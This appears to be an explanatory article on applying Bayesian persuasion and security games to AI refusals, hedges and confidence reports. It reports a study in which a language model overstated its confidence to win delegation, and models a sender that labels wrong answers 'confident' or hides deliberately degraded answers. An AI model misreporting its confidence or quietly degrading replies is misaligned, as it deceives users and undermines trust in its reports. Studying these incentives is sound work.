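# Information design for AI refusals and expressions of uncertainty

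## What a refusal or a hedge tells the user

Information design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies what an informed party, the sender, should reveal when other people, the receivers, will act on what they learn. The sender cannot pay a receiver or take options away from her, and controls only what she finds out. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) brings several older lines of work under this heading, including the study of communication in games and Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 model in which the sender settles in advance on a rule for what to reveal.

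When an AI chat model declines a request, attaches a warning or expresses doubt, the user has to decide whether to trust the reply, check it, rephrase the question or give up. The developer, which sets the model's response policy, usually cannot tell who the user is.

A parent clearing out a cupboard might ask "Which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix?", and so might someone who wants to make a toxic gas. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) created 45 requests of this kind, each neutral on its face, and gave each one a harmless motive and a harmful one. For instance, a request for classic jokes comes either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wants jokes to turn against a group of people. The parent and the humorist are benign users, who have a legitimate purpose. The other two are adversarial users, who want to cause harm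 or break the rules. The developer has only the wording to go on, and it is the same for both users in each pair.

### What the user cannot see

The developer and the model between them hold facts that the user would like to have. Information designers call such a fact the state.

Most obviously, a hedge can tell the user whether the answer is likely to be right. A model has some information about this, though it is imperfect. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) measured an average stated confidence of 82% on multiple-choice mathematics questions in a language model whose accuracy was 73%. The model was overconfident, but its stated confidence was still useful information for a user, because it averaged about 28 points higher on the questions the model got right than on those it got wrong.

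A user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its developer forbids the topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two types of refusal share a dominant direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern associated with refusing in general. Features specific to each type emerge sharply in the final layers. The experiments covered open-weight models in single-turn exchanges, so they do not establish what happens inside the large commercial systems. They do suggest that a model's internal activity can distinguish the two types even when the wording of the refusal does not.

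A user also cannot see whether anyone will review the request, which matters more to adversarial users than almost anything else. The user sees only one chat window and cannot tell which model replied. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI providers increasingly run several models that differ in capability, reliability and cost, and must decide which of them handles each task.

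The ignorance runs the other way too, since the user's purpose is private. The basic theory leaves that out: its receiver has no secrets.

### What the user can see

Everything the user observes counts as a message, even if no one meant it as one. Zheng and colleagues sort replies into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts them into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Neither scheme has a separate category for a warning, a hedge or a change of model, so a somewhat longer list is useful.

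| Message | In reply to the question about cleaning products | What the user still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The combinations to avoid, and why | Whether the answer is right |
| Partial answer | "Keep bleach away from other cleaners," and nothing more | Whether the model withheld the rest or lacked it |
| Refusal without a reason | "I can't help with that" | Whether the obstacle is ignorance or a rule |
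| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help, because this could be used to hurt someone" | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Warning | A notice that the developer may review the conversation | Whether anyone will |
| Hedge | The answer, plus "I'm not certain about this" | How likely the answer is to be wrong |
| Visible fallback | An answer from a weaker model, with a notice of the switch | What in the request set off the switch |
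| Hidden degradation | A deliberately weaker answer, with no notice | That anything unusual happened |

Silence belongs on the list as well. If a developer normally attaches a warning to reviewed requests, the absence of a warning is informative.

Partial answers are closer to hidden degradation than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no explicit sign of refusal. A user who takes such a reply for the model's best effort has received a degraded answer without being told. Adding a note that something is missing would make the same reply an honest partial answer.

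How much any of these messages conveys depends on when else the model would have sent it. A sender pools different states by using the same message for them, and separates them by using different messages. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and describes models that tend to answer decisively and use little hedging language. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of the accompanying explanation. Those models are long out of date, and the figure should not be applied to current ones, but the result is a clear example of pooling because the stated confidence did not help users tell good reasoning from bad.

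### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked when a sender can benefit from choosing what a receiver learns, if the receiver is fully rational and understands exactly what the sender is doing.

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same prior, a probability $\mu_0(\omega)$ for each possible state $\omega$.
2. Before the state is drawn, the sender picks a disclosure policy. This is a rule $\pi(m\mid\omega)$ that gives the probability of each message $m$ in each state; the literature calls it a signalling scheme. The receiver sees the rule.
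3. Chance draws the state, and the rule produces a message.
4. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule to a posterior, her new belief about the state:

$$\mu_m(\omega)=\frac{\pi(m\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(m\mid\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

5. She takes the action that is best for her under that belief. Both parties then receive payoffs that depend on the action and the state.

The sender's freedom has one limit. Weighted by how often each message occurs, the posteriors must average to the prior:

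$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\,\mu_m=\mu_0$$

A message that raises the receiver's belief must be balanced by another that lowers it, because the beliefs that result, weighted by the probability of each message, must average to the prior belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, so some disclosure policy can produce any spread of beliefs with that average.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants the just verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfectly revealing one, she convicts in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty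 defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating results then occur in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts 60% of them because, after each incriminating result, convicting is no worse than acquitting.

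One simplification turns up constantly in later work. Since all that matters in the end is what the receiver does, the sender can treat every message as a recommended action, so long as the receiver finds it best to follow. That requirement is the obedience constraint. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, write it as an inequality. For each recommended action $a$ and each alternative $a'$, with $u$ the receiver's payoff,

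$$\sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)]\ge 0.$$

The sender then looks for the policy that serves its own interest best among those that pass this test.

This analysis depends on the sender's commitment, which Lin and colleagues break into three acts: the sender chooses a policy beforehand, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. Without commitment, the interaction is cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982. In their model, an informed sender can say anything without penalty. Cheap talk can still carry information when the two parties want similar things, but it carries less as their interests diverge, and eventually none. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as in any alternative communication game, so their model gives an upper bound on what a developer could gain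 through its choice of messages.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and measure no real system.

Suppose a model's answer to a question is right with probability 0.6. Relying on the answer gives the user a utility of +1 if it is right and −3 if it is wrong, and ignoring it gives 0. If the user believes the answer is right with probability $\mu$, the expected utility of relying on it is $\mu-3(1-\mu)$, which is at least zero only when $\mu\ge 0.75$. So a user who knows only the prior probability of 0.6 ignores the answer.

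The developer knows whether each answer is right, and it wants the user to rely either way. The motive need not be sinister. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) names the ordinary version of it, an incentive to maximise engagement. The developer has two messages, "confident" and a hedge. It says "confident" whenever the answer is right, and with probability $q$ when the answer is wrong. After "confident" the user's belief is

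$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4q}.$$

At $q=0$, the policy is full disclosure. As $q$ rises, the message covers more wrong answers and the belief falls, reaching exactly 0.75 at $q=0.5$.

| Chance of "confident" when wrong ($q$) | Belief after "confident" | Share of answers the user relies on | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 80% | 0 |
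| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0% | 0 |

The developer's best policy is the middle row. (At a belief of exactly 0.75 the user is indifferent, and the theory conventionally breaks such ties in the sender's favour.) No set of messages could lead the user to rely on more than 80% of answers. The user relies on an answer only when their belief after the message is at least 0.75, and by the averaging rule their beliefs average 0.6 across all answers. If $r$ is the share of answers the user relies on, then $0.75r\le 0.6$, so $r\le 0.8$.

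Moving from full disclosure to the developer's optimum increases reliance by 20 percentage points, and the whole increase is reliance on wrong answers. Each of these wrong answers loses the user 3, for an average loss of 0.6, which cancels the entire gain from the right answers. The user ends up exactly as well off as they would be without the model, and no worse, because a user who understands the policy can always ignore it.

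Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, show that this result extends beyond the numbers chosen here. In their model, an AI sender sees a string of bits and a human receiver tries to guess them. The receiver wants as many correct guesses as possible, while the AI's objective is as many guesses of "1" as possible. When the bits are independent and the AI uses its optimal policy, the receiver does no better than she would from the prior alone. The AI can tune its recommendation on each bit until she is indifferent, as the developer does above. When the bits are correlated, she can do somewhat better, because a single message affects several guesses and the AI cannot always tune each one separately. But her score never exceeds 3/2 of what she would get from the prior alone, and the best example they construct, with six bits, reaches a ratio of 39/31,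 about 1.26. Like the developer in the example, their sender has no stake in the receiver's accuracy. A developer who lost as much as the user from misplaced reliance would choose full disclosure.

The result in the worked example depends on commitment. Without it, a developer who sees that an answer is wrong will still say "confident", because doing so carries no penalty and might win some reliance. The developer therefore says "confident" every time. The user foresees this, so the message leaves the belief at 0.6 and reliance drops to zero. Both sides would have been better off with full disclosure, but they can't achieve it through messages alone.

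The analysis assumes that the model knows for certain whether it is right, but real models do not. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest a way round this by defining the state as the most informative signal the sender could produce. "Right" then means something like "the model's own best check came out well", with payoffs adjusted for how often that check fails. The analysis also assumes that users reason like Bayesians who know the policy, and this is harder to fix. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which treats the choice of what an algorithm shows a human decision-maker as a disclosure policy, distinguishes sophisticated receivers from naive ones. In the worked example, a naive user who hears "confident" as "right" would keep relying on the model in the last row of the table and lose 0.6 on average, which is worse than having no model.

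### How far the theory has reached refusals

The theorems above were proved for specific models, so they support only limited conclusions about AI refusals. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a derivation of an optimal refusal policy from a persuasion model in which benign and adversarial users send the same requests. Treating a refusal or a visible fallback as a message in such a model is an analogy, and any advice to developers drawn from it rests on that analogy.

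The most closely related work is about confidence. In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that the uncertainty an AI system displays shapes how users come to rely on it over repeated use, and that designers should take this into account. Their framework takes the signalling rule as given, whereas Arghal and colleagues let the AI agent choose what to report. In their two-period game, the agent is either honest or strategic, and either more or less able. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task, and the user learns whether the task succeeded only if she delegated it. The agent can't commit to a reporting rule in advance, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

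They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They estimate that a user who takes these reports at face value loses 68% of what they could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71% of that loss, and even a user who knows the agent's reporting rule cannot recover that part. This is the closest existing work to the worked example, but it has reputation in place of commitment, includes no refusals, and has users who all want the same thing.

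A separate literature deals with adversaries. Kim and colleagues propose applying security games to AI safety. These games model a defender with too few guards and an attacker who studies the guards' routine. Kim and colleagues would use them to decide where to put scarce oversight when auditing training data, evaluating models before release, and choosing which model handles which task. Their proposal doesn't cover what to tell users about that oversight. Experiments on refusals, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, use no game theory and instead study how people react to actual wordings.

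Language models already appear in persuasion theory as senders, the parties who try to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to shift a second model's stance on contested claims and scored them by the gain defined in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. Stronger models achieved larger gains, and reinforcement learning substantially raised a small model's gains. So a language model can learn to reveal information selectively for a purpose, though the experiment did not test decisions about whether to decline a request.

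Chat systems reply in prose, which would also complicate applying the theory to refusals. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which studies persuasion aimed at machine receivers, notes that free-form text makes it intractable to write out the disclosure policy or compute exact Bayesian updates. A developer can partly address this by grouping replies into a few classes, as the table of messages does, but this ignores differences in wording within a class, which may matter. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the standard model, meaning wording that does not depend on the state but still shifts the receiver's starting belief. The paper proves that when the disclosure policy is fixed, the sender's payoff generally jumps as that starting belief changes. In the worked example, such a jump occurs if the user begins at 0.59 instead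 of 0.60. "Confident" then brings them to 0.742 rather than 0.75, and reliance falls from 80% to zero.

Users hold different priors about how good a model is, so a policy tuned to one exact prior is poorly suited to deployment. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a shared prior. Its sender learns from past data and publishes predictions that must be unbiased given the action they lead the receiver to take. With a single receiver, the method matches the payoff of a sender who knew the prior.

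## When an optimal disclosure policy exists and when it helps

In the worked example, comparing values of $q$ gave the developer's best policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a method that works for any payoffs, and with two states it requires only a pencil and a ruler.

### The concave closure

Put the user's belief that the answer is right on the horizontal axis and the developer's expected payoff on the vertical axis. If the developer earns 1 whenever the user relies on an answer, the payoff is a single step:

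$$\hat v(\mu)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\mu<0.75\\ 1 & \text{if }\mu\ge 0.75\end{cases}$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow call the smallest concave function that lies on or above this graph the concave closure, $V$. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph.) In the example, $V$ rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.75, then stays flat. They prove that the most a sender can earn when the prior is $\mu_0$ is $V(\mu_0)$. At the prior of 0.6, $V$ is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, which is the 80% reliance found earlier.

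This is because the sender's expected payoff is a weighted average of the graph's heights at the posteriors, using the same weights that average the posteriors to the prior. The concave closure at the prior is the greatest height any such average can reach.

The drawing also identifies the policy. At 0.6 the concave closure is on the line joining the beliefs 0 and 0.75, so the best policy produces those two beliefs, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Bayes' rule run backwards then gives the messages:

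$$\pi(m\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_m(\omega)\,\Pr(m)}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

The probability of "confident" is 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.5 for a wrong answer and 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1 for a right one.

Disclosure helps the sender exactly when $V(\mu_0)>\hat v(\mu_0)$. The table applies this to the same user and a range of priors.

| Prior that the answer is right | Reliance if the developer is silent | Reliance under full disclosure | Reliance under the best policy |
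|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.74 | 0% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When the model is right at least 75% of the time, the user relies on every answer even without hedges, and a hedge that changed their mind would reduce reliance. So a developer that cares only about reliance has no reason to hedge if its model gets 10% of its answers wrong.

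Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test for whether the sender can gain from disclosure. It doesn't require a graph, so it can be used with more than three states. The sender cannot gain unless it has information it would want to share. If it has such information, it gains whenever the receiver strictly prefers her current choice to every alternative, which is true at almost every prior when there are finitely many actions. Both conditions hold in the example. The developer would like the user to know when an answer is right, and at the prior of 0.6, the user's expected payoff from ignoring the answer is 0.6 higher than from relying on it.

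They also prove that whenever an optimal policy leads the receiver to take the sender's least-preferred action, she is certain that this action is right for her. In the running example, a user who reads "I'm not certain about this" can therefore be sure that the answer is wrong, because the model never attaches the hedge to a right one. The user is left uncertain only by "confident", which accompanies a wrong answer one time in four.

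### When to reveal everything or nothing

If the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, the concave closure is the payoff itself and silence is optimal. Suppose the user decides how much to use the model, rather than whether to rely on one answer, and use grows with the square root of belief. Silence then gives the developer a payoff of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$, while full disclosure gives 0.6.

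Full disclosure is optimal if the payoff is convex, meaning that it curves upward. This is true for a developer whose payoff is the user's own utility, $\max(0,\,4\mu-3)$, which is flat up to $\mu = 0.75$ and rises after that.

Most developers presumably care about both reliance and their users' welfare. Suppose the developer's payoff is 1 for each answer relied on, plus $w$ times the user's utility. Its payoff is 1 at a belief of 0.75, where the user's expected utility is zero, and $1+w$ at certainty. The straight line joining its payoffs at beliefs 0 and 1 passes above its payoff at 0.75 when $0.75(1+w)>1$, or $w>1/3$. Above that weight, the developer discloses everything. Below it, the optimal policy is the same as for a developer that gives its users' welfare no weight. At $w=1/3$, the weighted harm to a user who relies on a wrong answer exactly offsets the developer's gain from the reliance.

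Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which optimal disclosure is also all or nothing. A lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician who wants the socially best policy. The lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed goal. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, he commissions a study that fully reveals that policy, and if it has less than half, he commissions none. How extreme the fixed goal is doesn't affect his choice.

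### Existence and ties

The value $V(\mu_0)$ is always well defined, but a policy that attains it need not exist. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that one exists when there are finitely many states, both payoffs are continuous, and the receiver's set of actions is compact, as every finite set is. They also assume that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, as in the worked example. This makes $\hat v$ upper semicontinuous, so wherever its graph jumps, it takes the higher value. An online appendix extends their central result to state spaces that are compact metric spaces, such as all confidence levels from 0 to 1.

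Suppose the running example had the opposite rule, and a user at exactly 0.75 ignored the answer.

| Chance of "confident" when wrong ($q$) | Belief after "confident" | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.7538 | 79.6% |
| 0.499 | 0.7504 | 79.96% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0% |

The developer can come as close to 80% as it likes but never reach it, so for every policy there is a better one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) retells the prosecutor and judge example, in which the prior probability of guilt is 1/3. In its version, the prosecutor claims guilt for "just under half" of the innocent defendants, so that the judge is not indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

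The receiver's tie-breaking rule is usually a technicality. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) defines the sender's payoff as what the sender can secure however the receiver breaks ties. It notes that the rule does not matter for generic problems, because the sender can move the receiver's belief slightly away from the point of indifference. In the running example, a developer that aims for a belief of 0.76 still gets 78.9% reliance.

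A safety margin is not always possible. Suppose that relying on a right answer gained the user nothing over ignoring it, while relying on a wrong one still left the user 3 worse off. The user would then be indifferent when certain that the answer was right, and would ignore it if any less certain. Full disclosure would bring 60% reliance if the user relied on the answer when indifferent, and none otherwise. The developer could not add a safety margin, because no belief is higher than certainty. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) has an example in which the sender's equilibrium payoff is 0.5 when ties are broken in its favor. When they are broken against it, the sender does best to reveal nothing and gets 0.

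### The linear program

With finitely many states and actions, the search for the best policy is a linear program: it maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. In the form that Dughmi and Xu use, each message is a recommended action. With $v$ for the sender's payoff and $u$ for the receiver's, the sender solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\quad & \sum_{\omega}\sum_{a}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)]\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } a,a',\\ & \sum_a \pi(a\mid\omega)=1 \quad\text{for all }\omega,\qquad \pi(a\mid\omega)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

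The first set of constraints is obedience, and the rest ensure that the probabilities of the messages in each state add up to one.

For the running example, let $x$ be the probability of recommending reliance when the answer is right, and $q$ the probability when it is wrong. The developer maximises $0.6x+0.4q$ subject to the obedience constraint $0.6x-1.2q\ge0$. (The recommendation to ignore the answer has its own obedience constraint, but it does not bind.) Raising $x$ increases the payoff and loosens the constraint, so the developer sets $x=1$ and then raises $q$ to 0.5, the highest value the constraint allows.

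This form also shows that an optimal policy exists. At least one policy always passes the test, since the sender can recommend the receiver's default action every time. The policies that pass form a closed and bounded set, and a linear expression always reaches its maximum on such a set. The "≥" expresses the tie rule, and replacing it with ">" would remove the boundary where the optimum lies.

A disclosure policy needs only one message per user action, even though a model can phrase a reply in endless ways. Suppose a model uses twenty wordings, and twelve of them lead the user to rely on the answer. If a single wording replaces those twelve, the belief it produces is a weighted average of the twelve earlier beliefs. Relying was best at each of them, and expected utility is linear in belief, so relying is still best at the average. The user treats every answer as before, and nobody's payoff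 changes.

The argument fails when users differ, because a wording that persuades only trusting users must be kept separate from one that persuades everybody. If there are two actions and users can be ranked by caution, the policy needs one message for each type of user, which persuades that type and everyone less cautious, and one message that persuades nobody. Three types of user therefore require four messages.

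### Users who know things the developer does not

Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem still holds when the receiver has private information. They average the sender's payoff over what the receiver might know, then take the concave closure of that average.

Suppose half the users lose 3 from relying on a wrong answer, as before, and the other half lose 9, so that they rely only at a belief of 0.9 or more. The developer's payoff now has two steps, rising to 0.5 at a belief of 0.75 and to 1 at 0.9. The line from the origin to the top of the higher step passes above the lower one, so the developer should aim for 0.9. The "confident" label then applies to one wrong answer in six instead of one in two, and all users rely on 67% of answers. The less cautious users gain 0.4 on average, whereas they gained nothing when they were the only users. They lose this gain if they make up more than five-sixths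 of all users, because the developer then does better to return to the old policy, under which the cautious users never rely on the model.

A developer could ask users how cautious they are and tailor messages to their replies, though users could misreport. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that under certain conditions this achieves nothing that a single public policy could not. In their model, the receiver chooses whether to act. Acting is worth $\omega-r$ to him, where the state $\omega$ is between 0 and 1 and $r$ is his private cost of acting, which is independent of the state. The sender wants him to act and may also put some weight on his welfare. The proof shows that under any incentive-compatible arrangement, the receiver's expected utility is a convex function of his type $r$ and lies between his expected utilities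 under no disclosure and full disclosure. A public policy can produce any such function, and the receiver's utility determines the sender's.

Kolotilin and colleagues also study "upper censorship", a policy in which the sender reveals the exact state if it is below a threshold and otherwise says only that it is high. When the weight on the receiver's welfare is the same for all types, this policy is optimal for every prior and every weight if and only if the density of receiver types is log-concave, as the normal and uniform densities are. The threshold rises, so the sender reveals more, if the sender cares more about the receiver or if all receivers become more reluctant to act. By analogy, if $\omega$ is a chat model's confidence and $r$ is the confidence a user requires, the model would report low confidence precisely and describe all high confidence in the same words.

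The equivalence between asking and not asking holds whenever there are only two states, as in the running example. It can fail with three or more states if the receiver's utility is not linear in some transformation of the state. It can also fail when the receiver has more than two actions, as a chat user does when they can rely on an answer, check it or ignore it. Kolotilin and colleagues construct a three-action case in which the sender does strictly better by offering a menu of two reports. Each type of receiver picks one report and never sees the other, whereas a public policy would have to show everyone the information in both.

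Users may also have private information about the answer. A doctor reading medical advice from a model has some idea of whether it is sound. Guo and Shmaya (2019) study this case in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*. A sender wants a receiver to accept a project, and the receiver's payoff from accepting rises with the project's quality. The receiver has private evidence, which is more likely to be favourable when quality is higher. (Formally, the joint density satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property.) They prove that under the optimal policy each type of receiver accepts when the quality falls within an interval, and that a more optimistic type's interval contains a less optimistic type's.

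Their example is a shopping platform that wants to sell a product whose quality $s$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buying is worth $s-3/4$ to the customer. If he has no other information, the platform should tell him whether the quality is above 1/2, and he buys half the time. Suppose instead that he is an optimist with probability $s$ and a pessimist otherwise. According to a numerical solution of Guo and Shmaya's conditions, the platform should recommend the product to everyone when its quality is between about 0.66 and 0.88. It should send the same second message for qualities from 0.45 to 0.66 and from 0.88 to 1, and only optimists buy after reading it. The customer then buys about 45% of the time, compared with 37.5% under the best policy that persuades both types or neither.

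The platform groups its best products with mediocre ones and lets customers decide for themselves. Pessimists think the highest qualities are very unlikely, so the platform gives up few sales from pessimists by not recommending its best products, and including those products makes the shared message more attractive to optimists. A chat model that followed this policy would attach the same noncommittal hedge to its best answers and to some poor ones, and encourage users to rely on the answers in between. Guo and Shmaya show that asking receivers for their type does not help here either. Their result applies when the receiver has two actions, and *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) shows that nested policies of this kind can be suboptimal in a related setting.

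Better-informed users are not necessarily better off. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) shows that as the receiver's private information becomes more precise, the sender's and receiver's expected utilities can each rise or fall, because the sender adjusts its policy to what the receiver knows.

Guo and Shmaya assume that the sender wants every type to accept. This rules out adversarial users, because a developer would prefer that they give up. The equivalence result of Kolotilin and colleagues is broader, because an appendix extends it to payoffs that are linear in the state, including those of a sender who wants some types to act and others not to.

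### When a computer can find the optimum

A standard solver finds the best policy immediately when there are only a handful of states and actions. The problem becomes difficult when the receiver chooses among many options, each with its own unknown quality, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of options. Ten options with three possible qualities each give 59,049 states.

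In an example from Dughmi and Xu, an investor chooses between two stocks, each equally likely to be poor, solid or volatile. He cares only about short-term returns, which are highest for a volatile stock, while his adviser cares about long-run returns, which are good only for a solid one. The adviser's average payoff is 1/3 whether she tells him everything or nothing. It rises to 5/9 under the best policy, in which she recommends the solid stock when there is exactly one and otherwise recommends a stock at random.

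Whether this extends to many options depends on how their qualities are distributed.

| What the sender knows about the options | What Dughmi and Xu prove |
|---|---|
| Qualities are independent and follow the same known distribution | An algorithm finds an optimal policy in polynomial time |
| Qualities are independent but follow different known distributions | Computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard |
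| Any joint distribution, available only through samples | An algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in polynomial time, if recommendations may fall short of the receiver's best choice by up to $\epsilon$ |

A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a problem such as a logic puzzle, and computer scientists do not expect a polynomial-time method for that. The hardness result applies to computing the value of the optimum, so it does not rule out an algorithm that generates the right message case by case without computing that value.

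A simple scheme labels each option "high" or "low" independently of the others. When the qualities follow the same distribution and payoffs are nonnegative, this scheme achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. With two options and $\epsilon=0.1$, Dughmi and Xu's proof uses about 45 million samples. A refusal policy with a few states and the eight messages listed earlier would be far easier to compute. Supplying the probabilities and payoffs that go into the program would be harder for a developer than computing the policy.

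### When the developer does not know the prior or the payoffs

A developer doesn't know the exact probability that a given answer is right, but the running example tolerates some error. If the developer knows only that the prior is between 0.58 and 0.62, it can lower $q$ from 0.5 to 0.46. The user then relies on "confident" at any prior in that range, and at a true prior of 0.6 the user relies on the answer 78.4% of the time instead of 80%. The developer and user can also start from different priors without harm, as long as the developer knows both. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) works out which beliefs a sender can produce in that case and when the sender gains.

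Dughmi and Xu prove that if the sender can learn about the prior only by sampling, no fixed number of samples guarantees both exact obedience and a near-optimal payoff in every problem. They construct pairs of priors that are almost identical but require different policies, so an algorithm would have to tell them apart. Their sampling method therefore relaxes the obedience requirement.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) considers a sender who knows the receiver's utilities only to within small intervals and either maximises its worst-case payoff or minimises its regret. It shows that the sender can still get close to the full-information optimum exactly when the way ties break does not matter. The running example meets this condition. If the user's threshold could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.76, the developer aims for 0.76 and is sure of 78.9%. The variant in which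 a right answer gains the user nothing does not meet it, because if relying on a right answer were even slightly unpleasant, no message would persuade the user.

Greater uncertainty about receivers lowers the sender's payoff more. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021), the sender plans against an imagined opponent who sees the disclosure policy and then chooses the mix of receivers that is worst for the sender. Because the opponent can fit the mix to the policy, the payoff the sender can guarantee is in some cases strictly lower than what it would earn if it knew the worst mix in advance.

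The one-message-per-action rule can also fail when people settle for a choice that is nearly best, as they often do. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) allows the receiver to take any action that is not much worse than the optimum. Even with two actions and three states, a sender limited to one message per action can then lose half of the utility it could have obtained. The paper gives a different linear program for this case. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) requires every recommendation to beat the alternatives by a positive margin, which removes exact ties.

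Finally, users can look things up. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) describes a sender who judges each policy by the most damaging extra information the receiver might come across, with ties going against the sender. In the running example, a user whose belief is exactly 0.75 stops relying on the answer after the slightest unfavourable evidence. If any extra information could reach the user, the reliance a developer can count on at a belief $\mu$ falls from the step function to $\max(0,\,4\mu-3)$. That function is convex, so the developer's safest policy is to hedge on every wrong answer and accept 60% reliance.

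## Security games: warning and bluffing an attacker

In the models so far, the sender usually wants the receiver to act, whether by convicting, buying, or relying on an answer. A developer facing an adversarial user wants that user to give up, and has too few reviewers to check every request. We assume for now that only attackers react to the developer's messages, and that everyone else's requests only take up reviewers' time. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since about 2007, mostly for airports, coast guards and wildlife reserves. Their models show when a warning can deter an attacker even though no guard is present.

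### More targets than guards

A Stackelberg security game has a defender with a few guards and a longer list of targets. The defender commits to a random schedule that puts a guard on each target with some probability $z$, the target's coverage. The attacker watches for long enough to learn these probabilities, but he does not know where the guards are on any given day. He then attacks one target. Both sides' payoffs depend only on which target he chose and whether a guard was there. If a covered target pays him $U_a^c$ and an uncovered one pays him $U_a^u$, he expects

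$$U_{att}=z\,U_a^c+(1-z)\,U_a^u.$$

Suppose a developer has one reviewer, who can watch one of two topics each day. An unreviewed answer is worth 3 to the attacker on the first topic and 1 on the second. He loses 1 if he is caught on either, and the developer loses whatever he gains. If the reviewer always watches the first topic, the attacker asks about the second and gains 1. If she divides her days equally between the topics, he asks about the first and again gains 1 on average. If she chooses at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of watching the first topic, he expects only 1/3 from either, and no other schedule can limit him to less.

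Kim and colleagues list deployments of such schedules by the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and cite estimates that the schedules saved the US government more than $100 million. They say the approach would not carry over to AI unchanged, because an airport has a fixed list of places to guard, while people can ask a chat model for anything. A developer would also have to learn the payoffs as it went along, and those payoffs would shift quickly. Attackers can see only part of how a developer audits requests, but Kim and colleagues would still cautiously assume that an attacker knows the schedule.

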